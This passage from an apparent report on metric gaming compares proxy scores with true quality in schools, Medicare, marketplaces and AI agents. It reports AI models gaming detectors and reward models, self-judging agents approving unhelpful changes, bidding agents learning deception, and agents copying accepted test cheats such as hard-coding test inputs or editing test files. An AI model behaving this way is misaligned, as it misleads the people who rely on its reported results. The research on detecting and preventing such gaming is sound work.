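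Some contradictions appear only when the operator compares several accounts. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes research by Kaghazgaran and colleagues, who found that people who manipulate reviews behave only slightly differently from regular users, but that their social connections are more revealing. Other researchers found that groups of fake reviewers tend to review the same products within a short period. A review that looks ordinary by itself can therefore be suspicious because of who else reviewed the product around the same time.

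SWARM's collusion detector works in a similar way, penalising pairs of agents that interact unusually often. Groups that know about such tests can spread out their reviews or use accounts with no visible connection. These tactics slow them down and make each fake review more expensive, but also weaken the signal the tests rely on.

General searches for unusual records are less reliable. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues note in *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) that these methods assume manipulated records are outliers. If most sellers hide complaints, a seller who reports them will look unusual. Small changes to many records can also escape notice.

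A detector can be gamed along with the score it is meant to check. Sahoo and Shenk built a diagnostic score to catch gaming in their legal model, but the model learned in training to game that score too. They conclude that any evaluator relying on legible surface signals is vulnerable to the pressure it is supposed to guard against. A second signal helps an operator little if the same behaviour inflates both.

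### Waiting for later outcomes

Some evidence arrives late. For example, a buyer may discover the errors in an address list, and complain, only when letters start coming back. Suppose 60% of bad lists and 10% of good ones lead to such a complaint within six months. This signal alone has a TV of 0.5, so the best gate that uses it has error rates that sum to 0.5 or less, even if the sellers' other records have become almost useless.

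The operator still has to pay sellers before then, but it can keep a deposit until the late complaints arrive. If poor work saves a seller $10 per job and the deposit is $200, disappearing is profitable only after more than 20 bad jobs. Without a deposit, a seller can collect its payments, close the account and return under another name.

Sellers can also adapt without leaving. They might favour buyers who rarely use their lists, or offer a private refund to anyone who discovers an error. Both tactics make the delayed record look better. Late complaints are still an observable that sellers can influence, but they have to keep doing so for months.

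### Changing the weights or planting a loophole

An operator can also change the scoring rule and see who responds. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people manipulate an input less when its weight falls. The operator could therefore lower one input's weight for a random half of sellers and compare them with the other half, since changes in the market would affect both equally.

A change in the observables after the score is reweighted doesn't prove gaming, because real effort also responds to the weights. If complaints count for more, some sellers will hide the complaint form and others will check their work more carefully. Checking should also lengthen jobs and reduce rework, whereas hiding the form changes only the number of complaints. To distinguish the two, the operator has to know which observables change together when work really improves.

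A seller that recognises the experiment can keep its behaviour constant until the experiment ends, though it gives up some points. It can also imitate the other changes that real work would cause. The experiment is more informative if sellers can't tell when it is running and have to spend resources on each additional imitation.

The operator can also score the same records under several sets of weights. The idle seller beats the average honest agent under equal weights but falls far behind when task progress counts heavily, and such a reversal is worth investigating. But if the idle seller also falsely reports complete progress, its score barely changes between weightings and the test no longer catches it.

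A related method from AI training aims to prevent gaming instead of detecting it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains agents against a set of plausible proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so an agent gains less by exploiting the quirks of any one proxy. The method offers less protection against a trick that raises every proxy in the set.

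Planting a loophole can produce much clearer evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known opportunities for cheating to test environments so a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used them. A marketplace could do this with a button that appears to delete complaints but secretly logs every click. Honest sellers would have little reason to press it. A seller that doesn't press it may still be cheating, because it could have recognised the bait and used a different trick.

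### Ranking agents by how they treat similar cases

Chang and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody has labelled any records as gamed. Their main example is US health insurance. Private insurers that contract with Medicare, the public programme for people aged 65 and over, report their members' diagnoses to the government, which uses them to decide how much to pay the insurers. Reporting extra diagnoses to get more money is illegal but costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

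In the model, an insurer whose members have a true diagnosis rate d* chooses the reported rate d that maximises

R(d) − λ·c(d − d*)

R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game. If R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, the insurer reports d* + 1/(2λ).

Suppose one insurer has λ = 10 and fairly healthy members, with a true rate of 5%, and reports 10%. Another has λ = 30 and a true rate of 12%, and reports about 13.7%. The first insurer exaggerates three times as much, but an auditor who started with the highest reported rate would pick the second.

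We can't determine λ itself from the records. A reported rate of 10% could come from an insurer that invented every diagnosis or from one that told the truth. But if two insurers had the same members, the one with the lower λ would report more diagnoses. Chang and colleagues therefore estimate what each insurer would have reported for the other's members, using a model trained on members' characteristics and insurers' reports. They compare every pair this way and use the results to rank the insurers.

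The causal method was tested on simulated data with 20 agents, where it was known who gamed most. When agents served very different populations, inspecting the top seven agents in its ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard outlier detector caught 52%, and seven random inspections would catch 35%. Ranking agents by their payouts did worse than chance when the populations differed most. When the populations were alike, the causal method lost its advantage over the outlier detector.

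The test on real data was much less conclusive. Data from private insurers were not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used claims for 37,893 Medicare enrollees and treated each US state as an agent. They ranked the states by how often enrollees received a diabetes diagnosis in 2019, adjusting for demographics and 2018 diagnoses. They had no record of which states gamed more, so they compared the ranking with 104 statistics about health care in each state.

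Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of how common for-profit providers were, which fits the suspicion that these providers exaggerate more. But the strongest of the five was only 0.29, and only that one had a p-value below 0.05. Among 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five such results. Differences in the quality of care could also explain the ranking, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, because a state whose doctors test more people will find more real diabetes.

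The main obstacle to using the method in a marketplace is that it attributes every remaining difference between agents to gaming. If a seller gets fewer complaints than others on similar jobs because their work is better, the method would rank the best seller as the worst offender. It suits claims about facts that don't depend on the seller's skill, such as whether a list was difficult enough to qualify for a surcharge.

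An agent could also defeat the comparison by altering the characteristics that the method treats as true. In the Medicare test, these included diagnoses that health-care providers had recorded the previous year. A provider that exaggerated every year would make its later diagnoses look more justified. An insurer could also seek out members unlike any other insurer's, leaving no similar cases to compare. If all insurers exaggerated equally, the ranking would not reveal it, because it shows only which insurers game more than others.

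Chang and colleagues propose using the ranking to choose whom to monitor or audit. They recommend first running it alongside existing audits without acting on the results, partly because some of the people and organisations it flags would be less able than others to defend themselves.

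## How far apart do score and quality move when both are measured?

The most direct way to find out how much of a score's rise reflects better quality is to measure quality separately, in a way that people have little reason to game. Some of the oldest such comparisons come from American schools. Many states have attached rewards and penalties to their own tests, while the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has sampled pupils since 1969 with few consequences tied to the results.

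### School tests with and without consequences

Education researchers use the term "score inflation" for gains on a test that do not reflect gains in learning. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list it among the common side effects of judging schools by test scores, along with cheating and a narrower curriculum. They also stress that evidence of a test's accuracy gathered when little depended on the results does not justify using the test to hold schools accountable.

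In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to finish high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and, in some cases, paid. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's questions looked very similar.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with gains on NAEP. Trained outsiders administer NAEP, and each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover more of a subject than a single exam paper. The researchers put the two tests on one scale by expressing gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. For comparison, smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

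Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth graders in Texas rose by 0.31 on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP, so the NAEP gain was about 42% of the state gain. Pupils of colour gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, but only 0.15 on NAEP, so their NAEP gain was as little as about 31% of their state gain. Even the NAEP gains may overstate the effect of the Texas programme, because reading scores were rising nationwide. White fourth graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more on NAEP than white fourth graders nationally, and pupils of colour gained no more than their peers elsewhere.

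The results in mathematics were better. Texas fourth graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, far more than the country as a whole, but their gains on the state test from 1994 to 1998 were much larger. Texas eighth graders improved only slightly more than the nation on NAEP, while their state scores rose sharply.

The state test was also misleading about whether black students in Texas were catching up with white students. On NAEP, white fourth graders led black fourth graders in reading by a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly more than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and shrinking quickly.

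Klein and colleagues did not establish why the tests diverged. They thought it plausible that schools were drilling pupils on the types of question used in the state test. Some of the divergence could reflect real learning that NAEP doesn't test, but they doubted that reading and mathematics could be so different in Texas. Two other factors probably made the inflation look smaller than it was. Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP, which would raise its NAEP average, and some pupils already scored near the top of the state test and had little room to improve.

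Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the other two, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's results on the state tests barely predicted its results on these three, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. For individual pupils, the correlations with the state tests were higher, at 0.42 to 0.53. This difference may be because some schools prepared their pupils for the state test far more than others did. However, with only 20 schools, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be clearly different from zero, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from this sample.

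Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein and colleagues worked, had recently praised Texas for its NAEP results. The two reports addressed different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as seemingly contradictory. The earlier team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. A state can do well in that comparison even if scores on its own test exaggerate its progress.

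### Kentucky and the national picture

Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, according to Education Week (2008). The testing researcher Daniel Koretz called the state-test gain "bogus". *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, a RAND report by Koretz and Barron, had examined the state's gains, and Klein and colleagues cite it as evidence of score inflation.

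Kentucky's teachers similarly attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). Koretz explained in another Education Week piece (2008) that preparation can inflate scores only if something about the coming test is predictable, such as its content, format or scoring. Aligning a test closely with a published list of standards can make this worse, because it directs attention to the way the standards present each skill.

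Kentucky's later results show that an outside test can also be flawed. The state's average in fourth-grade NAEP reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. But Lauress Wise pointed out that the share of pupils excluded from the test because of disabilities or limited English also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below everyone else, leaving them out would have added about two points to the average, about a third of the gain.

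Wise used excluded pupils' scores on the state test to estimate how they would have done on NAEP, and still found a significant gain. A critic told Education Week (1999) that this compared "apples to oranges". Wise's estimate also relied on the state test, whose gains were in doubt.

A National Academies panel looked beyond single states and reviewed research on 15 programmes that gave incentives to schools, teachers or pupils, according to *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Education Week (2011) reports that the average gain from holding schools to account shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations when researchers used outside tests such as NAEP. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

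Some of the real gains were larger. Bellwether's *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability* (2020) cites research by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob on No Child Left Behind, the 2001 federal law that required states to hold schools to account for test results. Dee and Jacob found significant NAEP gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics after the law, particularly for low-income, Black and Latino pupils. So the incentives may have improved learning, but the state tests often made them look far more effective than they were.

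The cause of the inflation is also in dispute. *Source of Lake Wobegon* challenges the common view that high stakes alone explain it. The paper argues that if they did, inflation should be worse in grades close to a high-stakes exam and in states with higher stakes, and coaching by itself should raise scores. Comparing a state test with NAEP can show how large the inflation is, but it can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effects of a predictable test or lax supervision.

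### From reward models to agents that judge themselves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar divergence in AI in 2022. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard and optimised language models against other reward models that imitated it. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, as in the earlier example of rising pressure on a flawed proxy. But the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment did not measure how people would have judged the answers.

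*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), the source of the earlier example of an AI agent editing a web page, used simulated customers instead of a gold model. The agent was trying to increase signups, which a simulator calculated from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button to press, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator, which ran on a separate network.

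The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change: accepting the agent's own word, asking a stronger AI model, or checking the simulator. Each method had three runs of six changes, for 54 changes in all. The agent claimed that all 54 were improvements, but 56% of them left signups unchanged or lower in the simulator.

| Who approved changes | Approved changes that did not help | Signups at the start | Peak | End |
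|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 33.3 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI model | 44% | 33.3 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 33.3 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The simulator approved only changes that raised signups, so its record was perfect by definition and signups could never fall from their peak under this method. The informative results are those for the agent and the stronger model, because the design did not fix their error rates.

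In one run, the agent's first three changes removed unnecessary steps and rewrote a weak page, and signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added customer testimonials and other conventional touches, each of which reduced signups, and the run ended at 91. The agent recorded six improvements, but only three were real. Its record was therefore a poor guide to individual changes, although the run as a whole succeeded in almost tripling signups.

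The stronger model made errors because it couldn't see how customers reacted. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check on the page, such as having an email field. The same model made no errors there, while half of the changes that the self-judging agent approved still achieved nothing. A capable judge can therefore be reliable on one task and fail on another, depending on whether it can see the evidence of success.

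This was a small pilot with one agent model. The size of the gap also depends on the simulator, which never rewards testimonials but penalises larger pages. The original plan counted an approved change as an error only if its effect was exactly zero. By that definition, every error rate in the table would be zero, because all the unhelpful changes that the agent and the stronger model approved made things worse. The change of definition is sensible and the paper discloses it, but it came after the plan was written.

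The agent was also probably mistaken rather than gaming, since it could not see what its changes did. The commercial deployment that prompted the experiment provides a case that looks more like gaming. Over six weeks, an agent loop judged its own work by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the business. It approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while traffic, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Once its work had to pass an outside check for real results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is a single case with no comparison group, but the agent's behaviour seemed to follow what counted as progress.

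The simulator is also an imperfect measure of quality. It counted removing an email verification step as an improvement because more people signed up. The stronger model had rejected that change on the grounds that it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might well have rejected it too.

### Satisfied customers whose tasks failed

Operators often rely on ratings of how well a conversation went. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (*GAUGE*, September 2026) tested whether such ratings show if an agent has done its job. AI agents from six providers handled requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A mostly automatic check of the company's database then showed whether each agent had completed the task.

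Three people who did not know the outcomes rated 150 of the conversations. They were satisfied with 40 (a rating of at least 5 out of 7), but the agent had failed in 23 of those, or 57.5%. The failure rate across all 150 conversations was 57.3%, so a satisfied rating gave essentially no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

The sample deliberately included both weak and strong agents, so 57% is not a typical failure rate. In the main set of conversations, 40.2% of tasks failed. An AI judge that saw only the conversation and rated it as a customer would did little better than chance, since 32.7% of the conversations it approved were failures. The figure was 20.0% for a judge that also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was told to check whether the agent followed company policy and resolved the problem. As in the website experiment, access to more evidence made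 a large difference.

Bodhwani and colleagues also deliberately weakened an agent, for example by limiting how many steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction barely changed. The better-informed judge's score did fall, but only from 0.54 to 0.21. The weakened version that people rated most highly stopped partway through its task and achieved nothing.

Recording whether a conversation ended normally, much as the marketplace records whether a job has closed, was even less useful. It detected agents that broke off early, but 96.5% of the 1,485 failures in the main set ended normally.

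Still, the better-informed judge was good at telling strong agents from weak ones. Across 25 versions of the agents, its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. Averaging over many conversations removes much of the error in individual verdicts. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. An operator could use such a judge to screen out bad agents, but not to choose between two good ones.

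The pattern also appeared in mathematics tutoring, where 12 of the 31 sessions that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had led to a wrong answer. The study's main limits are its simulated customers and small panel of raters. Nobody had trained or selected the agents to please these raters or judges, so *GAUGE* measures how weak the proxy is before anyone games it.

A judge's instructions can also affect its errors. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used a small AI model to judge attempts at similar customer-service tasks. The model passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with generic instructions and 11.5% with instructions refined on attempts whose outcomes were known. The difference is three attempts, so it may be luck.

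### Coding tests and maintainers' judgement

In software, automated tests often serve as a proxy for quality. The SWE-bench benchmark gives AI models real problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and checks their solutions by running each project's own tests. Sounding confident doesn't change the test results, which removes one common way to game a judge.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Remembered solutions make a model look more capable than it is, while faulty tests make it look less capable.

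The two errors can cancel out in the total without making the benchmark accurate. Suppose a model can solve 70 out of 100 problems without relying on memory. If faulty tests reject 10 of its correct solutions and it passes 10 other problems from memory, it scores 70, but 20 of the individual results are misleading. If developers then train it to satisfy the faulty tests, its score may rise to 80 although its ability hasn't improved. Correcting the tests would have raised the score by the same amount, but by counting the correct solutions they had rejected rather than through gaming.

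Passing the tests is also a lower standard than being good enough to use. Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, can reject a working change because it is hard to read or does more than anyone asked for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them into the project. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. That score doesn't show how many changes pass tests but are rejected by maintainers, because it comes from different problems from SWE-bench's. Measuring that would require running tests on the same changes that maintainers review.

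Related work gives mixed evidence on the size of the problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes a benchmark called SpecBench, in which the gap between agents' scores on tests they can see and tests they can't grows steeply with task length. It also describes EvilGenie, in which an AI judge reading the code was highly effective at detecting cheating and hidden tests added little. Cheating may be easier to catch in code than in most other work because the evidence is often in the code itself.

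### Which pattern is most common?

The cases in which a proxy rose can be grouped by what happened to quality, including some from earlier sections.

| What happened to quality | Cases |
|---|---|
| It rose, but by less than the proxy | Reading and mathematics in Texas; the self-judging website agent from start to finish; reward models under light optimisation |
| It stayed flat | The six-week business deployment |
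| It fell | Reading in Kentucky, slightly; the website agent after its peak; reward models under heavy optimisation; heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania; the legal model trained on citations and jargon |

When results are measured over a whole programme, partial improvement is the most common outcome in this evidence. Most of the school comparisons show it, including the small average gain that the National Academies panel found across many programmes. True quality fell mostly when agents could raise the proxy without doing the real task, or when optimisation continued after the easy improvements had run out. Counting entries is a poor way to judge how common each outcome is, because the website agent and the reward models each appear twice, at different stages.

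*GAUGE* fits none of the rows because it compared agents at one point in time and did not follow a score as it rose. It found that satisfaction did not predict success, which suggests that an operator who rewarded satisfaction could end up in any of the three rows.

Gaming probably looks more common than it is because of how researchers choose what to study. Texas attracted attention because its gains were extraordinarily large, and Klein and colleagues began their comparison after noticing an odd relationship between the state test and their own. In AI, researchers often design an experiment to produce the failure they want to study. For example, Sahoo and Shenk rewarded their legal model for jargon, a proxy that few operators would choose.

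Other gaps in the evidence could hide gaming. Researchers can compare score and quality only where a second measure exists, and people who know about that measure may behave better because of it. A marketplace that never checks an address list has no such measure, and its sellers risk the least by inflating their scores. The second measure may also share the proxy's faults, as NAEP did when states excluded more of their weaker pupils. Researchers then count part of the inflation as real improvement.

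## What changes when many agents are scored and compete?

A lone agent that games its score harms the people it works for. In a marketplace, a seller that does this also takes jobs from honest sellers, and other sellers can copy its methods. Some markets let agents rate one another, so they can trade or buy good ratings.

### How gamers take over a market

Suppose a market scores two kinds of seller with SWARM's formula. Honest sellers average p = 0.74, and 74% of their jobs are beneficial. Gamers average p = 0.76, the same as the idle seller with a clean record, but only 50% of their jobs are beneficial. Under the payoffs in SWARM's baseline scenario, an honest seller's half of the measured surplus is 0.61 and a gamer's is 0.64. If honest work costs 0.20 per job and gaming costs 0.05, honest sellers net 0.41 and gamers net 0.59.

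No seller changes its behaviour, but each type's share of the market grows in proportion to its payoff. The ratio of gamers to honest sellers therefore grows by a factor of 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44, each round.

| Round | Share of gamers | Average p | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.742 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.745 | 0.680 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.621 |
| 12 | 90% | 0.758 | 0.525 |

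The operator sees a slight, steady improvement while true quality falls. Charging sellers for harm speeds up the gamers' takeover, because the charge also depends on p. If each seller bears half the measured harm, an honest seller pays 0.26 per job and a gamer pays 0.24. The honest seller's payoff drops to 0.15 and the gamer's to 0.35, and gamers hold more than half the market after three rounds.

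Economists use the term "adverse selection" for a process that drives out the better sellers. The classic case is George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a bad one is worth $5,000 to a buyer and $4,000 to its owner. Buyers who cannot tell them apart, and who expect half the cars to be bad, will pay at most $7,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are left on the market.

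Akerlof's buyers know that bad cars are common, so they offer less. In the scored market, average p rises, so buyers have no reason to pay less and bad work keeps its price. Aiersilan and Savitt treat a negative quality gap as the sign of adverse selection, but gamers can hide this sign. If this market accepted only gamers and rejected only honest sellers, the measured gap would be +0.02 and the true gap −0.24.

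Science offers some real-world evidence of selection. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and methodologists have urged researchers to raise it since 1962. *The natural selection of bad science* collected 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011 and found an average power of only 0.24 for small effects, with no improvement over time. This fits the paper's argument that small studies survive because they produce publishable results with few resources, though tight research budgets could produce the same pattern.

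Rewarding agents for checking earlier work may not stop the decline. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* found a coding error in the original simulation that had prevented a laboratory's willingness to repeat earlier studies from affecting its success. With the error corrected, the replication rate rose to nearly 100%, because careless replications were an easy way to publish. Once standards had fallen far enough, careless new research became more rewarding than careless replication, and the replication rate fell again. A marketplace that paid sellers to recheck one another's jobs could get equally careless rechecks.

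Selection for output can also favour careful work. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, modelled laboratories that can use theory to choose hypotheses more likely to be correct. These laboratories evolved careful methods even without replication, and false positives fell to a technical minimum.

Agents that rewrite their own methods can change a market even if none of them is replaced. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 fictional scenarios. The client, also an AI model, saw only the bidders' claims, while an auditing model could compare those claims with each bidder's true abilities. After a bidding session, the agents could reflect on the result and revise their instructions once.

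With no instruction about deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of statements containing deception rose for every model, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. The agents may also have improved their bids in other ways, so deception may not explain all the extra wins.

Some agents that Ying and colleagues steered towards honesty won often, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract. But by the study's count, the honesty-guided versions of Gemini and Kimi K2 made more false claims per session (5.3 to 5.4) than agents that revised themselves freely (about 3.7), so their success is weak evidence that honest bidders can win. The client never saw any finished work, so bidders faced no penalty for false promises.

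### Copying a cheat that worked

Gamers need several rounds to win business from honest sellers, but a visible trick can spread much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each with its methods and predictions fixed in advance. The agents got programming problems in which the expected answer to one test was wrong, so every correct program failed that test. They were told not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

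An agent cheated if its program passed the faulty test by breaking these rules. It might recognise particular test inputs and return the expected answers, adjust a value to satisfy the test, or alter the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheating program that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

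Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. How much the rejected examples contributed is unclear, because agents with an empty record had cheated at rates from 6% to 44%, depending on what their instructions said about acceptance.

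Two explanations fit these results, and both may be true. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed their behaviour so much. The record also gives them a working method, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after a rejection.

A warning from an honest agent worked much better when the cheat had not yet been accepted. After a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the record showed that it had been accepted. An operator who pays for gamed work and corrects the mistake later may therefore be too late to stop other agents from learning the cheat.

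Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings.

The habit did not always carry over to new work. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if the first agent had started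 with an empty record.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This difference between models may depend on the task, since Vaid cites research by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

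The experiments also left honest agents no way to pass. In a market where good work earns a high score too, agents would have less reason to copy a cheat.

### When agents rate one another

Agents can judge one another fairly well when they have little to gain from judging badly. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) evaluated 12 AI agents that set tasks, answered them and graded one another's answers, but did not compete for work. Their grades aligned strongly with accuracy on two standard tests. The grades also depended on whether the judge knew who wrote an answer, the order in which answers were presented and how severe the judge was.

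Once ratings bring in jobs, two sellers can both gain by giving each other top marks. Ratings can also drift upwards without any agreement. If the average is 4.7 out of 5, a satisfied buyer who gives a 4 lowers the seller's average, so a buyer who wishes the seller well gives a 5. This raises the average and gives the next buyer more reason to do the same. Fear of retaliation also pushes ratings up. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, because dissatisfied buyers were afraid to complain.

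Fake reviews can also make honest sellers' good reviews less valuable. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) cites research on Amazon which found that fake reviews mislead buyers directly and erode trust in ratings generally.

Faking ratings costs very little in ERC-8004, one of the first large reputation systems for AI agents. It is a set of public registries on blockchains where anyone can list or rate an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 150,000 ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in January 2026 until mid-May. Owners may not rate their own agents, but they can easily open another account and rate them from it.

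To raise an average rating from m to a target τ, an attacker has to add about

k = n × (τ − m) / (v − τ)

ratings at the maximum v, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with two ratings averaging 80 out of 100 needs only two perfect ratings to reach 90. For the median agent, one was enough. It cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum.

The system did not enforce a maximum. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Using the median instead of the mean would prevent this, because an attacker would then have to control about half the ratings.

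Xiong and colleagues looked for coordination by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. On Ethereum, 73.5% of reviewers' accounts shared a funding source with others, and without their ratings, 15.8% of the rated agents would have had no valid ratings left. The corresponding figures were 59.2% and 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain, and 90.6% and 86.8% on Base. Unrelated people can use the same service to fund their accounts, so a shared source does not prove that one person controls them. But the largest groups also went from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which suggests automation.

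Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspicious ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. At least 98.7% of all ratings came without proof of a payment or a task, and the study did not measure the agents' true quality. It shows that the scores are untrustworthy, but not how many bad agents gained customers from those scores.

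One defence is to base ratings on payments, which makes the ratings more expensive to fake. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate a provider by how payments connect it to providers that a buyer already trusts. They tested this with simulated attackers, using the payment histories of 813 buyers. Manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that looks for buyers with similar habits. But a payment shows only that somebody bought the work, which may still be poor.

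Agents that rate their competitors can also mark them down. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated academic peer review and found that collusion and sabotage reinforce each other. Assigning reviewers at random gives more protection as the pool grows. With five colluders in a pool of 50, a randomly chosen reviewer of one colluder's paper has about an 8% chance of being another colluder, and in a pool of 5,000 the chance is under 0.1%. Letting reviewers bid for papers defeats this protection, because colluders can ask for each other's work. Language-model agents also engaged in a form of in-group sabotage that the payoffs alone did not predict.

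Giving more weight to raters with a good record helps only if the record is hard to fake. *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which agents gain influence when the opinions they backed later win credible support, with a bonus for backing them early. In simulations, the system recovered from a mistaken majority faster than simple voting did. The paper acknowledges that it can fail when coordination drives the changes in support. A group acting together could create a trend and earn the early bonus for it. The system penalises sudden support from agents with low credibility, but a group that built up credibility first would avoid much of that penalty.

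### Failures that need several parties

Competition can waste effort even if gaming leaves every seller's rank unchanged. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a model in which agents share a fixed resource in proportion to what each spends to get it. Anything they spend this way is no longer available for using the resource.

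Suppose n identical sellers compete for jobs worth V in total, and each seller's share of the jobs equals its share of all spending on gaming. Each seller does best by spending V(n − 1)/n². With V = $100, a single seller spends nothing, two sellers spend $25 each, and ten spend $9 each, or $90 altogether. Each of the ten gets a tenth of the jobs, as it would have without gaming, but together they keep only $10 of the $100 after what they spent.

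Accidental steering, another of Manheim's failure modes, occurs when actions that are harmless one at a time add up to something harmful. Suppose the operator's staff can examine 100 disputed complaints a month, and each of 50 sellers disputes two. If every seller starts disputing three, staff will face 150 and may begin to remove complaints without reading them. No seller could have caused this alone or would necessarily have foreseen it. Manheim gives the real example of two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

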